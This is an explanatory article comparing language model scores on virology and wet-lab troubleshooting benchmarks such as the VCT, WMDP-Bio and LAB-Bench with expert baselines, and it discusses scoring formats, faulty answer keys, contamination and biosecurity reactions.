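# Language model scores on virology and wet-lab troubleshooting tests compared with expert scores

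## What the tests ask and how models are compared with experts

AI companies, governments and research groups test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on written biology questions and compare the models' scores with those of biologists. Since about 2024, the models have outscored PhD-level biologists on a growing number of these tests. Some tests cover textbook knowledge, and others cover practical problems in a wet lab, where people handle biological samples and reagents. The practical tests attract interest because a model that can explain a failed experiment would be useful to researchers, but it might also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon and lacks the training.

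Such a test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A score of 44% on a benchmark can be poor or remarkable, depending on what the questions require, what score guessing would produce, and how experts did on the same material.

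### Four kinds of question

Suppose a student wants to copy a stretch of DNA from a houseplant leaf. The usual method is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), in which an enzyme doubles the DNA with each cycle of heating and cooling. The student then runs the product through a gel, where a successful copy appears as a bright band.

A knowledge question on this might be which enzyme builds the new DNA strands, and any textbook has the answer. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and other fields. Much of it consists of such questions, and Ho and Berg liken many of its items to a science quiz. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models since late 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, short questions with one correct answer are an effective measure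 of what a system knows, but knowledge alone does not show that the system can help a scientist.

A troubleshooting question on the same reaction might instead describe a leaf sample that gives no band, while a control tube with purified DNA and the same reagents gives a strong one. The student dilutes the leaf extract tenfold and tries again, and a band appears. The test-taker has to explain why. The control rules out bad reagents and a broken machine. Getting more product from less extract suggests that something in the leaf was blocking the enzyme and that dilution reduced its concentration. The textbook fact about the enzyme is necessary but not enough to reach the answer. It helps to have tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. (This is a mild example, since many handbooks do mention the problem.) The best-known test of this kind is the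 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI built a similar set of 50 open-ended questions from troubleshooting steps that virologists and molecular biologists had been through in their own careers. It describes the set in its December 2024 system card (a safety report issued with a model) for o1.

In other tests, the question-writer puts an error into a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In the houseplant case, the writer might lower the temperature of the step that separates the two DNA strands, state that the reaction gave no product, and ask which line caused the failure. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe how they make such questions. Hired specialists change one detail of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that an unambiguous bad result would follow.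 They then write a question that gives the result and asks for the error. The prompt requires the answer to name a single error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once. LABBench2 succeeds LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks whose protocol section, ProtocolQA, works the same way. *K-Bench* (2026), which surveys such tests, notes that BioLP-bench also uses protocols with planted errors.

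Planting errors in a protocol is easier than collecting real failures, and a well-written error has an unambiguous answer. But a planted error is always in the written protocol, whereas the leaf extract's fault was not in any instruction. Ho and Berg add that it is unclear how well ProtocolQA's artificial errors reflect real ones, and that a person at the bench could look up the correct protocol.

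Image questions show either figures from scientific papers or laboratory photographs. FigQA, a part of LAB-Bench, uses figures from papers. Its successor gives the model the image alone, the whole paper, or only the question, in which case the model has to find the paper first. AISI's image questions use laboratory photographs and imitate a novice asking for help with colonies in a petri dish, contamination or an instrument reading. Troubleshooting questions often require reading an image too. Of the 279 questions in the July 2026 edition of the VCT, 172 require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its first open-weight model. A text-only score therefore covers just 107 questions, well under half of the test.

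### Answer formats and what guessing earns

On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options and one right answer, a random guesser scores 25% on average, and someone who can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the rest scores 50%.

A multiple-response question offers several statements, and the answerer must select every correct one and no incorrect one. The VCT uses this format with exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the selected set is exactly right. Reflection writes the rule as

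accuracy = (number of questions where the selected set equals the correct set) / (number of questions)

so that four right decisions out of five earn nothing. Each statement is either in the selection or out of it, which makes 2ⁿ possible selections for n statements. VCT questions have between four and ten. Random selection succeeds about 1 time in 16 (6%) with four statements and about 1 time in 1,024 (0.1%) with ten.

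Exact-match scoring also produces low scores for people who know the material well. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets a four-statement question right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time and a ten-statement question right only 35% of the time. At 80% per statement, the figures are 41% and 11%. A low expert score on an exact-match test is therefore compatible with experts knowing most of the material, and a score of 22% does not mean that experts are wrong about virology in general four times out of five.

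Open-ended questions have no answer options, so the chance score is practically zero. AISI's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* gives two reasons for preferring them: they resemble how people use chatbots, and they stop a model from reaching the answer by eliminating wrong options. The drawback is that someone has to grade free-text answers, which are typically 100 to 400 words long in AISI's tests. AISI's written guidance distinguishes correct, partially correct and incorrect answers. SecureBio's open-ended test, World Class Bio, uses a list of what an answer must and must not contain.

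The grader is usually another language model. AISI checks its automated grader against human experts, typically on 50 answers from each markedly stronger or unfamiliar system. It reports agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. AISI also checks for bias, because a grader that marked humans down would make the models appear to be ahead.

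Percentages from different test formats shouldn't be compared directly. When Laurent and colleagues moved from LAB-Bench to LABBench2, the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower, depending on the model and the type of task. They attribute the drop to the combination of open answers and more realistic settings, so it is unclear how much of it the format alone explains.

### What it means to beat the experts

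An expert baseline is a score that represents how human specialists did on a test, and tests differ in which score they use. If five virologists score 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, their mean is 26% and their median (the middle score) is 20%. A model that scores 24% beats the median but not the mean, and a model that scores 40% beats both but not the top scorer.

For World Class Bio, Reflection uses a reference mark of 14%, which SecureBio says exceeds the mean score of the biologists it tested. For two other SecureBio tests, on molecular biology and on human pathogens, the marks are 33% and 31%, which SecureBio says exceed the experts' median. A model that passes one of these marks has therefore exceeded the experts' mean or median by at least a small margin.

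A stricter comparison uses expert consensus, the answers a group of experts agrees on. For one multiple-choice test, OpenAI's o1 system card reports a median expert score of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. Every model in the comparison beat the median, but none beat the consensus.

SecureBio also reports an expert percentile, the share of tested experts whom a model outscores on the questions each expert answered. The 100th percentile means that the model beat every expert tested. How strong that result is depends on how many experts were tested and how many questions each one answered, since experts often answer only some of them. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it placed the model in the 100th percentile on World Class Bio, although the model did not outscore one expert, who had answered only two questions. Ignoring that expert is reasonable,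 but the case shows that some of the individual comparisons rest on very few answers.

Baselines also differ in who counts as an expert. AISI's group consists of PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, which is not bench experience. The developer of BioLP-bench says, in the discussion under the online post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, that he used graduate students because of limited funds, while LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists. Test conditions matter too. AISI suggests that experts with ample time and web access approximate the upper bound of human ability, and that novices in a hurry are closer to an average user. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore want any report with a human baseline to give the number of participants, their qualifications, the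 summary statistic, the time they had and the resources they could use. Press material rarely includes these details. For example, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states in its headline findings, without a statistic, that systems are "outperforming PhD-level researchers" on knowledge tests.

A crossing is the first time a model scores above a stated expert baseline. Each baseline has its own crossing, so in OpenAI's example the median baseline had been crossed but the consensus baseline had not. A result has at least three dates: when the developer released the model, when someone tested it, and when the tester published the score. AISI says it saw the first model outperform experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024. The public report came out on 18 December 2025, according to Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most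 Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts*, so a chart by publication date would put the event about a year and a half late. Testing can also come before release, as it did when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. The release date is the most useful for questions about the pace of progress, and SecureBio plots its scores that way. A crossing date with no other label means the release date.

### How large is the lead?

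Once a model is past the baseline, there are two common ways to express the margin. With m for the model's score and b for the expert baseline:

relative score = m / b − 1

share of the gap closed = (m − b) / (100% − b)

The relative score divides the model's advantage over the experts by the experts' score, while the share of the gap closed divides that advantage by the points the experts missed.

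In 2025, a model scored 43.8% on the VCT. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg. AISI reports that experts scored 44% on its biology troubleshooting questions and that the best models scored almost 90% higher. It doesn't state the models' absolute score, but 44% × 1.9 is about 84%.

| Test | Model | Expert baseline | Relative score | Share of the gap closed |
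|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 43.8% | 22.1% | 43.8 / 22.1 − 1 = +98% | 21.7 / 77.9 = 28% |
| AISI biology troubleshooting | about 84% | 44% | about +90% | about 40 / 56 = 71% |

The VCT model roughly doubled the experts' score but still got more than half the questions wrong, while the best models AISI tested missed about 16% where experts had missed 56%. The VCT lead is therefore slightly larger as a ratio of model score to expert score, but the AISI lead is two and a half times as large when measured as a share of the gap between the expert score and a perfect score.

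The relative score favours tests on which people do badly. A perfect model would reach +352% against an expert baseline of 22.1%, but only +127% against a baseline of 44%. The share of the gap closed has a maximum of 100% on every test, but small differences in score change it a lot when experts already score close to 100%. If experts score 90%, a model at 95% has closed half the gap with five extra points, and a few questions with faulty reference answers could produce or erase that lead.

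Correcting for guessing also changes the relative score but not the share of the gap closed. If experts score 40% and a model scores 60% on a four-option test, the model's relative score is +50%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 15 and 35, which raises the relative score to +133%. The model closes a third of the gap between the expert score and a perfect score either way, because the correction lowers the expert, model and perfect scores by the same 25 points. The share of the gap closed is therefore safer for comparing tests with different answer formats, provided the baselines are comparable.

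## Multiple-choice tests of biology knowledge

Models first reached expert scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests of biology knowledge, all of which predate 2025. In a June 2025 review, Ho and Berg plotted successive models' scores on eleven public tests, nearly all of them in biology. In early 2023, the models mostly scored below the human baselines. By the time of the review, they had clearly passed the baselines on most of the tests and were approaching full marks.

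### What the tests ask

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general exam in 57 subjects, including college biology and virology. Students helped its makers collect questions from free online sources, according to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Many of the virology questions come from a textbook.

In PubMedQA, the test-taker reads the abstract of a medical research paper without its conclusion and answers the paper's research question with yes, no or maybe. This depends more on reading a summary of evidence than on recall. Specialists wrote GPQA's graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search.

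WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions on topics close to dangerous knowledge and removed anything they judged too sensitive to publish. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The March 2024 version has 1,520 biology questions, while the version in Ho and Berg's review has 1,273.

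Two parts of LAB-Bench also test biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In SeqQA, test-takers work with biological sequences such as DNA. CloningScenarios contains multi-step problems about cloning, in which a researcher inserts a piece of DNA into a carrier molecule so that cells will copy it.

Ho and Berg took the human scores for MMLU's biology questions, PubMedQA and GPQA from a 2025 comparison by the researcher Lennart Justen. They took those for WMDP-Bio from a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, and used scores that LAB-Bench's makers had collected for the LAB-Bench parts.

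### When models passed the experts

The model scores in the table come from Li and colleagues, Gema and colleagues, the AI Frontiers commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), and two safety reports on the Grok models: xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026). xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI between the two reports. A dash marks a score that Ho and Berg plotted without printing the number.

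| Test | Human score (source) | Model scores, by release date | When models passed the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | – (Justen) | GPT-4, March 2023: 93.9% on college biology | probably between early 2023 and June 2025 |
| MMLU virology | no separate score | GPT-4, 2023: 58.2% on all questions, 86% on sound ones | unclear, because of wrong answer keys |
| PubMedQA | – (Justen) | – | probably between early 2023 and June 2025 |
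| GPQA biology | – (Justen) | – | probably between early 2023 and June 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | 60 or 61% (RAND) | GPT-4, March 2023: 81.6%; o1, late 2024: about 87%; Grok 4.1, November 2025: 87%; Grok 4.6, August 2026: 90.0% | 2023 at the latest |
| SeqQA | – (makers of LAB-Bench) | – | probably between early 2023 and June 2025 |
| CloningScenarios | 60% (makers of LAB-Bench) | Grok 4, 2025: 45%; Grok 4.1, November 2025: 46% | not by these two models |

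The wide date ranges are based on Ho and Berg's statement about "most" benchmarks, so one of these tests could be an exception. The date for WMDP-Bio can be narrowed further, because GPT-4 scored about 20 points above the human score. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year before the WMDP questions were public and about two years before the RAND report, so nobody could have noticed when a model first passed the human score.

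GPT-4, however, took the longer version of the test. If the later version only dropped questions, and GPT-4 had answered all 247 dropped questions correctly, its score on the rest would still be about 78%, above the experts' score. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 65.5% in Li and colleagues' comparison, but the same worst case would put it at about 59%, just below the experts.

The more frequently quoted comparison is from AI Frontiers, which reports that o1 scores around 87% on WMDP and human experts score 60%. It does not specify which part of WMDP, but the 60% almost certainly refers to biology, because xAI lists human baselines of 61% for biology and 43% for chemistry. xAI's biology figure confirms the human baseline, but the o1 score comes from AI Frontiers alone (one of its writers advised the WMDP project). The score is plausible, since xAI reports 87% for both Grok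 4 and Grok 4.1. If the AI Frontiers figures are accurate, o1's relative score is +45%, and it closed about two thirds of the gap between the experts and a perfect score.

CloningScenarios is an exception to the general pattern. Ho and Berg called LAB-Bench largely saturated in June 2025, yet five months later Grok 4.1 scored 14 points below humans on this part of it. Another developer's model may have already passed the experts by then, and Ho and Berg did use results from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Still, a test is hardly saturated if a leading developer's newest model answers fewer than half the questions correctly. xAI notes that its model does worse than people on questions with several reasoning steps. That would make sense, because one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong, as one wrong statement does under exact-match scoring.

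### Wrong answer keys

In Li and colleagues' MMLU results, Zephyr-7B scored 65.3% on college biology, the larger open model Yi-34B scored 88.2% and GPT-4 scored 93.9%. On virology, they scored 52.4%, 56.6% and 58.2%. The gap between the weakest and strongest models was almost 29 points on college biology but only about six on virology, as if something were limiting the stronger models' virology scores.

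The audit by Gema and colleagues explains much of this. They drew 100 questions at random from each MMLU subject and had 14 experts check them for errors. The experts found errors in 57 of the virology questions. About a third of the virology sample had a wrong answer marked as correct, and many other questions were too unclear to answer. The questions with wrong answers marked as correct were often fairly simple, which made the auditors suspect that something had gone wrong when the makers of MMLU copied the material from its source. They estimate an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, far lower than for virology. College biology isn't among the eleven subjects in which they report errors in more than a tenth of the questions.

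The 57% error rate depends on the auditors' judgement. Their agreement on virology was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed perfectly about which formal logic questions had errors. But even a much lower error rate would distort the results.

The ten models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. GPT-4 went from 60% to 86%, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from 16th place to a tie for first. With only 43 sound questions, each answer is worth more than two percentage points, so the new ranking, like the old one, means little. Anyone relying on the published scores would have concluded that these models were mediocre at virology.

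How much faulty questions shift the date when models overtake experts depends on where the human score comes from. If experts and models answered the same questions, wrong answer keys lower both scores. Suppose a model is 20 points ahead of the experts on sound questions and level with them on faulty ones. With 57% of the questions faulty, the measured lead is 0.43 × 20 = 8.6 points. The model is still ahead, so the date doesn't change, though a narrow lead might become too small to distinguish from noise.

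If the expert score comes from a correctly marked exam, errors in the answer key of the model's test mean that the model's score passes the expert score later or not at all. If the key is wrong on a third of the questions, a model that always gives the true answer can score at most about 67%, which is still below experts who scored 80% on the other exam.

### Questions in the training data

Leaked questions shift the date in the opposite direction, making models appear to pass experts too early. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include a public test and its answers. This overlap, called contamination, raises the model's score without changing the experts' score.

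A little contamination is enough when the scores are close. Take a model that would score 55% on questions it had never seen, against experts at 60%. If it has memorised c of the questions, its measured score is

c + (1 − c) × 55%

which passes 60% once c exceeds 11%.

A large lead over experts is much harder to explain by memorisation. If a model were only as good as the experts on questions it had not memorised, and its whole lead came from memorised ones, then o1 would have to have memorised about 68% of the questions on WMDP, because it closed 27 of the 40 percentage points between the expert score and a perfect score.

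The WMDP crossing in 2023 is unlikely to reflect training on the test questions, because Li and colleagues published them in March 2024, after the release of GPT-4, Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B. Those models may well have seen the papers behind the questions, but so might a human expert, and learning from papers is what a knowledge test is supposed to measure. Later models such as o1 and Grok could have seen the questions themselves in training.

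MMLU is more exposed to memorisation, because its questions were online before MMLU existed. Gema and colleagues found a hint of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the marked answers on faulty questions at least as often as on sound ones. A model that reasons its way to the true answer shouldn't be able to do that. There was no such hint in virology, where the models did far worse once the faulty questions were included. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation of the virology answer key, although a model could have memorised some of the sound questions without affecting this result. The documented problem with MMLU virology is its answer key, and correcting it raises the models' scores.

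### What saturation hides

A model can outscore experts on a test that is still far from saturated. Ho and Berg think Anthropic confused passing the expert baseline with saturation when it described the VCT as saturated, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. WMDP-Bio is much closer to saturation. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 80.7% on a set of practical LAB-Bench questions, up from 71.1% for Grok 4.5, while the WMDP-Bio score fell from 90.9% to 90.0%. On a test of 1,273 questions, a score near 90% can shift by a point or two by chance, so the drop is no evidence that the newer model knows less.

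An average score near the maximum can also hide how much models have improved. For example, on a test with 80 easy questions that every recent model gets right and 20 hard ones, a model that solved 5 of the hard questions would score 85%, and a model that solved 15 would score 95%. The scores differ by only 10 points, but the second model solved three times as many of the hard questions, which are the only ones on which recent models differ.

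In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed benchmark results with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from which answers were correct. They concluded that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. A flat average score on an old test is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving at biology.

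The highest achievable score is also unclear. If 7% of a test's answer keys were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 93%, and a model scoring 90% could improve by only about three points. WMDP-Bio was checked more carefully than MMLU, but without an audit of its keys it is hard to say how much of the last 10% is due to missing knowledge and how much to bad questions.

The human score is also uncertain. On a four-option test, people who know 48% of the answers and guess the rest will score about 61% on average, so the WMDP-Bio baseline is consistent with specialists knowing about half the material. xAI warns that human baselines of this kind probably understate how well experts do on questions in their own area. A model that scores 90% has outscored the experts who took the test, but it might not outscore a group in which each question went to the expert best placed to answer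 it.

### Tests still in use in 2026

By June 2025, the biology tests that developers reported most often were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. MMLU's biology questions, PubMedQA and the GPQA biology questions were not among them. SpaceXAI reported a similar set of tests in August 2026. It used WMDP-Bio and the practical LAB-Bench questions in multiple-choice form, along with the VCT and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, LAB-Bench's protocol test. It left out the three older tests and no longer printed human scores beside the results. The LAB-Bench score also combines protocol, sequence and cloning questions, so it doesn't show whether Grok 4.6 now scores higher than people on cloning.

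The most likely reason for dropping the older tests is that they are no longer useful for assessing safety. Ho and Berg point out that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Once every leading model scores high, the test can't show that any of them adds little risk. Li and colleagues had suggested that a WMDP score above some threshold could trigger closer examination of a model. If that threshold were the human score, GPT-4 would have exceeded it in 2023, as would every stronger model since.

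Ho and Berg say developers keep running saturated tests because it takes less work than writing new ones and allows comparison with other companies' models. Li and colleagues also built WMDP partly to test "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model after training, and a high starting score is an advantage for that purpose. Their method cut Yi-34B's score on WMDP-Bio from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's college biology score fell only from 88.2% to 81.9%, but its MMLU virology score fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, so the method had also removed a good deal of ordinary virology.

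## The Virology Capabilities Test and its 2025 result

The VCT covers the practical laboratory problems that these knowledge tests leave out. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published its first results in April 2025. OpenAI's o3, which had come out a week earlier, scored 43.8%. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

### How virologists wrote the questions

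SecureBio recruited question-writers by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, according to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The writers needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six on average. They wrote about problems from their own laboratory work. In a typical question, the writer describes the virus, the cells, the conditions, the time elapsed and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. The test covers methods that could be used for both research and misuse, as well as closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous.

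Other experts then anonymously reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio also dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of more than 500 submitted questions, 322 remained, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The web filter removed questions that a layperson could answer by searching, which helps explain why the experts scored poorly even with internet access. The filter probably hinders language models less. SecureBio thinks the models have pieced together practical knowledge from fragments in papers, patents and online forums that no single search would find.

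Published accounts give three different numbers of experts. SecureBio's figure of 68 counts the people who submitted the original questions. AI Frontiers writes that 57 virologists co-developed the test, which may count only those whose questions survived the review, though the commentary doesn't state this. A smaller group took the test, three dozen according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), and that number can be checked against the published results.

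### The comparison with experts

Each expert named the areas they knew best, and SecureBio assembled a matching set of questions. According to AI Frontiers, the experts had no part in writing or reviewing the questions they answered. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts taking the VCT and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They answered in the same multiple-response format as the models.

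The two headline scores don't refer to the same questions, because o3 answered the whole test and each expert answered only a selection. If the experts' fields happened to contain the harder questions, the difference between 43.8% and 22.1% would exaggerate o3's lead. The expert percentile avoids this problem by comparing the model with each expert on that expert's own questions. An invented example with five experts shows the calculation:

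| Expert | Questions answered | Expert's correct answers | Model's correct answers on the same questions | Model ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| B | 8 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| C | 12 | 3 | 3 | no (tie) |
| D | 10 | 2 | 5 | yes |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | no |

The model outscores three of the five experts, which puts it in the 60th percentile. One more correct answer on C's questions would raise it to the 80th. The size of the lead doesn't affect the percentile, so beating D by three questions counts the same as beating B by one. Expert E, who answered only five questions, counts as much as C, who answered twelve.

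On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. SecureBio and AI Frontiers also report 53%, 67%, 75%, 81% and 89% for other models. Press reports put the number of experts at three dozen, which is almost certainly exact, because 36 is the only group size between 30 and 40 that fits all six percentages. In a group of 36, o3 outscored 34 experts and the other models outscored 19, 24, 27, 29 and 32. Two virologists therefore matched or beat o3 on their own questions, and each expert accounts for almost three percentage points. AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of experts out of 36.

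### Why virologists scored so low

SecureBio had expected the experts to do better. It points out that each answer key represents what a few virologists agreed on, so a low score means that individual experts often miss their field's consensus. It attributes the models' success to training data that contains the views of many specialists, from which the models reproduce something like the wisdom of a crowd.

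Pooling experts' judgments could raise their scores considerably under exact-match scoring. If each question has five statements and a virologist judges each statement correctly 75% of the time, a virologist working alone gets 0.75⁵ = 24% of the questions right. If three such virologists vote on every statement and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84.4% of the statements and gets 0.844⁵ = 43% of the questions right. These hypothetical scores are close to the actual scores of the experts and o3. Real virologists share some misconceptions, so three of them would gain less from voting, and the calculation is not evidence that o3 works like a panel. It does show that a model can nearly double the experts' score while being only about nine percentage points more accurate on each statement.

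Virologists normally pool their knowledge. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the VCT remembers showing pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues during a PhD, and says that the test simulates this kind of consultation. The rules for the expert baseline did not allow it. The 22.1% is therefore the score of a virologist working alone with a web browser for up to half an hour, and a laboratory group that discussed the same questions might do considerably better.

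### Which models had already passed the typical virologist

The table lists the April 2025 results by release date. The scores come from SecureBio, the trade outlet eWeek and the TIME article by Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* (2025). SecureBio and AI Frontiers give the percentiles, and the numbers in brackets are based on a group of 36. A dash marks a figure that none of these sources reports.

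| Model | Release | Score on the whole test | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | 67% (24) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | – | 53% (19) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 26.9% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% (27) |
| o1 | late 2024 | – | 89% (32) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% (29) |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 37% | – |
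| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% (34) |

eWeek lists DeepSeek-R1 at 38.6%, which would be the second-best result, but that model can't read images. The figure probably covers only the 101 text-only questions, since 39 correct answers out of 101 is 38.6%. eWeek also gives 35.4% for an earlier OpenAI model that it calls GPT-4. This is unlikely to be GPT-4o. Chow reports that a preview of GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by almost ten points, so if GPT-4o had scored 35.4%, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 45%, more than o3, which had the highest score in the study.

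SecureBio names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the first model to beat the median virologist, which puts the date at February 2024. In a December 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai said that GPT-4o had matched the median virologist in the virologist's own narrow area of expertise. That fits GPT-4o's result of 19 out of 36, one more than half. Cai did not say that GPT-4o was the first, so the talk doesn't change the date to May 2024.

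The February date is still uncertain because Google and OpenAI both updated these models during 2024 without changing their names, so SecureBio may have tested a version newer than the original release. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet results have clearer dates. The June 2024 version scored above the experts' mean, and the October version outscored three quarters of the experts. Models therefore passed the experts' mean by June 2024 and their median between February and October.

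By the time SecureBio published, nearly every leading model had scored above the experts' mean. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions one exception. SecureBio stresses that the first models to outscore the experts were ordinary chatbots. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed in late 2024 and widened the lead.

### Why OpenAI reports an expert score of 40%

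In August 2025, OpenAI published a much higher average human score, 40%, on what looks like the same kind of test. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download and modify, includes a safety test of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. OpenAI describes the questions as fully held out, meaning that they should not have been in the models' training data. Every model in the comparison scored above the human average, and o3 scored highest.

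OpenAI let models browse the web during this test. It blocked a list of websites, used an automated classifier to look for cheating and had people review the suspicious cases. Because the gpt-oss models can't read images, it also ran text-only versions of the questions.

The gap between 40% and 22.1% is most likely due to the answer format. OpenAI labels its test as multiple choice, while SecureBio used multiple-response questions for its expert baseline. Ho and Berg list three formats for SecureBio's questions: multiple choice with a single correct option, multiple-response and open-ended. They note that multiple-response is the hardest of the three for models.

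A rough estimate suggests that the format is enough to explain the gap. An expert who knows the answers to 22.1% of the questions and guesses the rest would score

22.1% + 77.9% × 25% = 41.6%

with four options and one correct answer. With five options, the result is 37.7%. OpenAI's 40% lies between the two. The estimate is crude, because an expert who can't judge every statement correctly may still recognise the best option or rule out a bad one, which would push the single-choice score higher.

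The questions also differ somewhat. According to Ho and Berg, the VCT used to be called VMQA, and some developers tested their models under the old name. OpenAI's set has 28 more questions than the final VCT, so it is probably a version from before SecureBio had finished removing questions. The model card supports this. OpenAI reports that it updated "an out-of-date virology evaluation" in response to comments on its methods from outside reviewers, including SecureBio, and that it also ran the final 322 questions. However, the description of the results still refers to 350 questions and a baseline of 40%.

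Images are a less likely explanation, because Reflection reports an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions of the 2026 edition, about the same as the 22.1% on the original test. OpenAI doesn't describe the people who scored 40%. They may have had different qualifications or answered questions outside their specialities, but a weaker match between people and questions would have lowered their score, so it is a poor explanation for a higher one.

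The two baselines are therefore compatible, but each applies only to its own version of the test. A score of 41% is barely above the expert average on OpenAI's version but almost double the experts' mean of 22.1% on the final VCT. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, which is also above the 22.1% baseline.

### How virologists and biosecurity researchers responded

Chow asked Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, about the study. Inglesby said models could help scientists in countries that lack this expertise to work on local diseases, but would also let many more people with much less training manipulate viruses. He called for a legal requirement to evaluate models before release, because voluntary measures depend on how conscientious each company is.

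The researchers sent the companies their results months before publication. xAI acknowledged the study in a draft risk framework in February 2025 and said it might train its Grok models to decline harmful virology requests. OpenAI told TIME that it had added safeguards against biological misuse to o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic reported VCT scores in its safety documents without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment.

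Others have questioned how well troubleshooting scores indicate real-world risk. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it tests tacit knowledge of virology, but they doubt that any multiple-choice test can show that a model would enable an amateur. Written tests don't measure manual skill or whether someone could get access to a suitable laboratory. They add that experts on synthetic virology don't seem to regard manual skill as more important than the other obstacles, so a model that supplies the remaining know-how could still matter. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, has also written a preprint on the gap between test scores and real-world risk, which he announced in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

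The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. This supports the sceptics, but it also supports the choice of test, since finding out why an experiment failed is one of the skills that make the work difficult. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, said in the same article that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. That would have been a problem with o3, which got 56% of the VCT questions wrong, although exact-match scoring may have counted some nearly right answers as wrong.

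The strongest claim about the result came from people connected with the test. In AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that public models with these skills raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reason that only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions use language models. The numbers may be right, but Hendrycks and Hiscott treat everyone with access to a model as if they had a virologist's skills. The VCT can't show that access gives people those skills, because it tests the model without a user.

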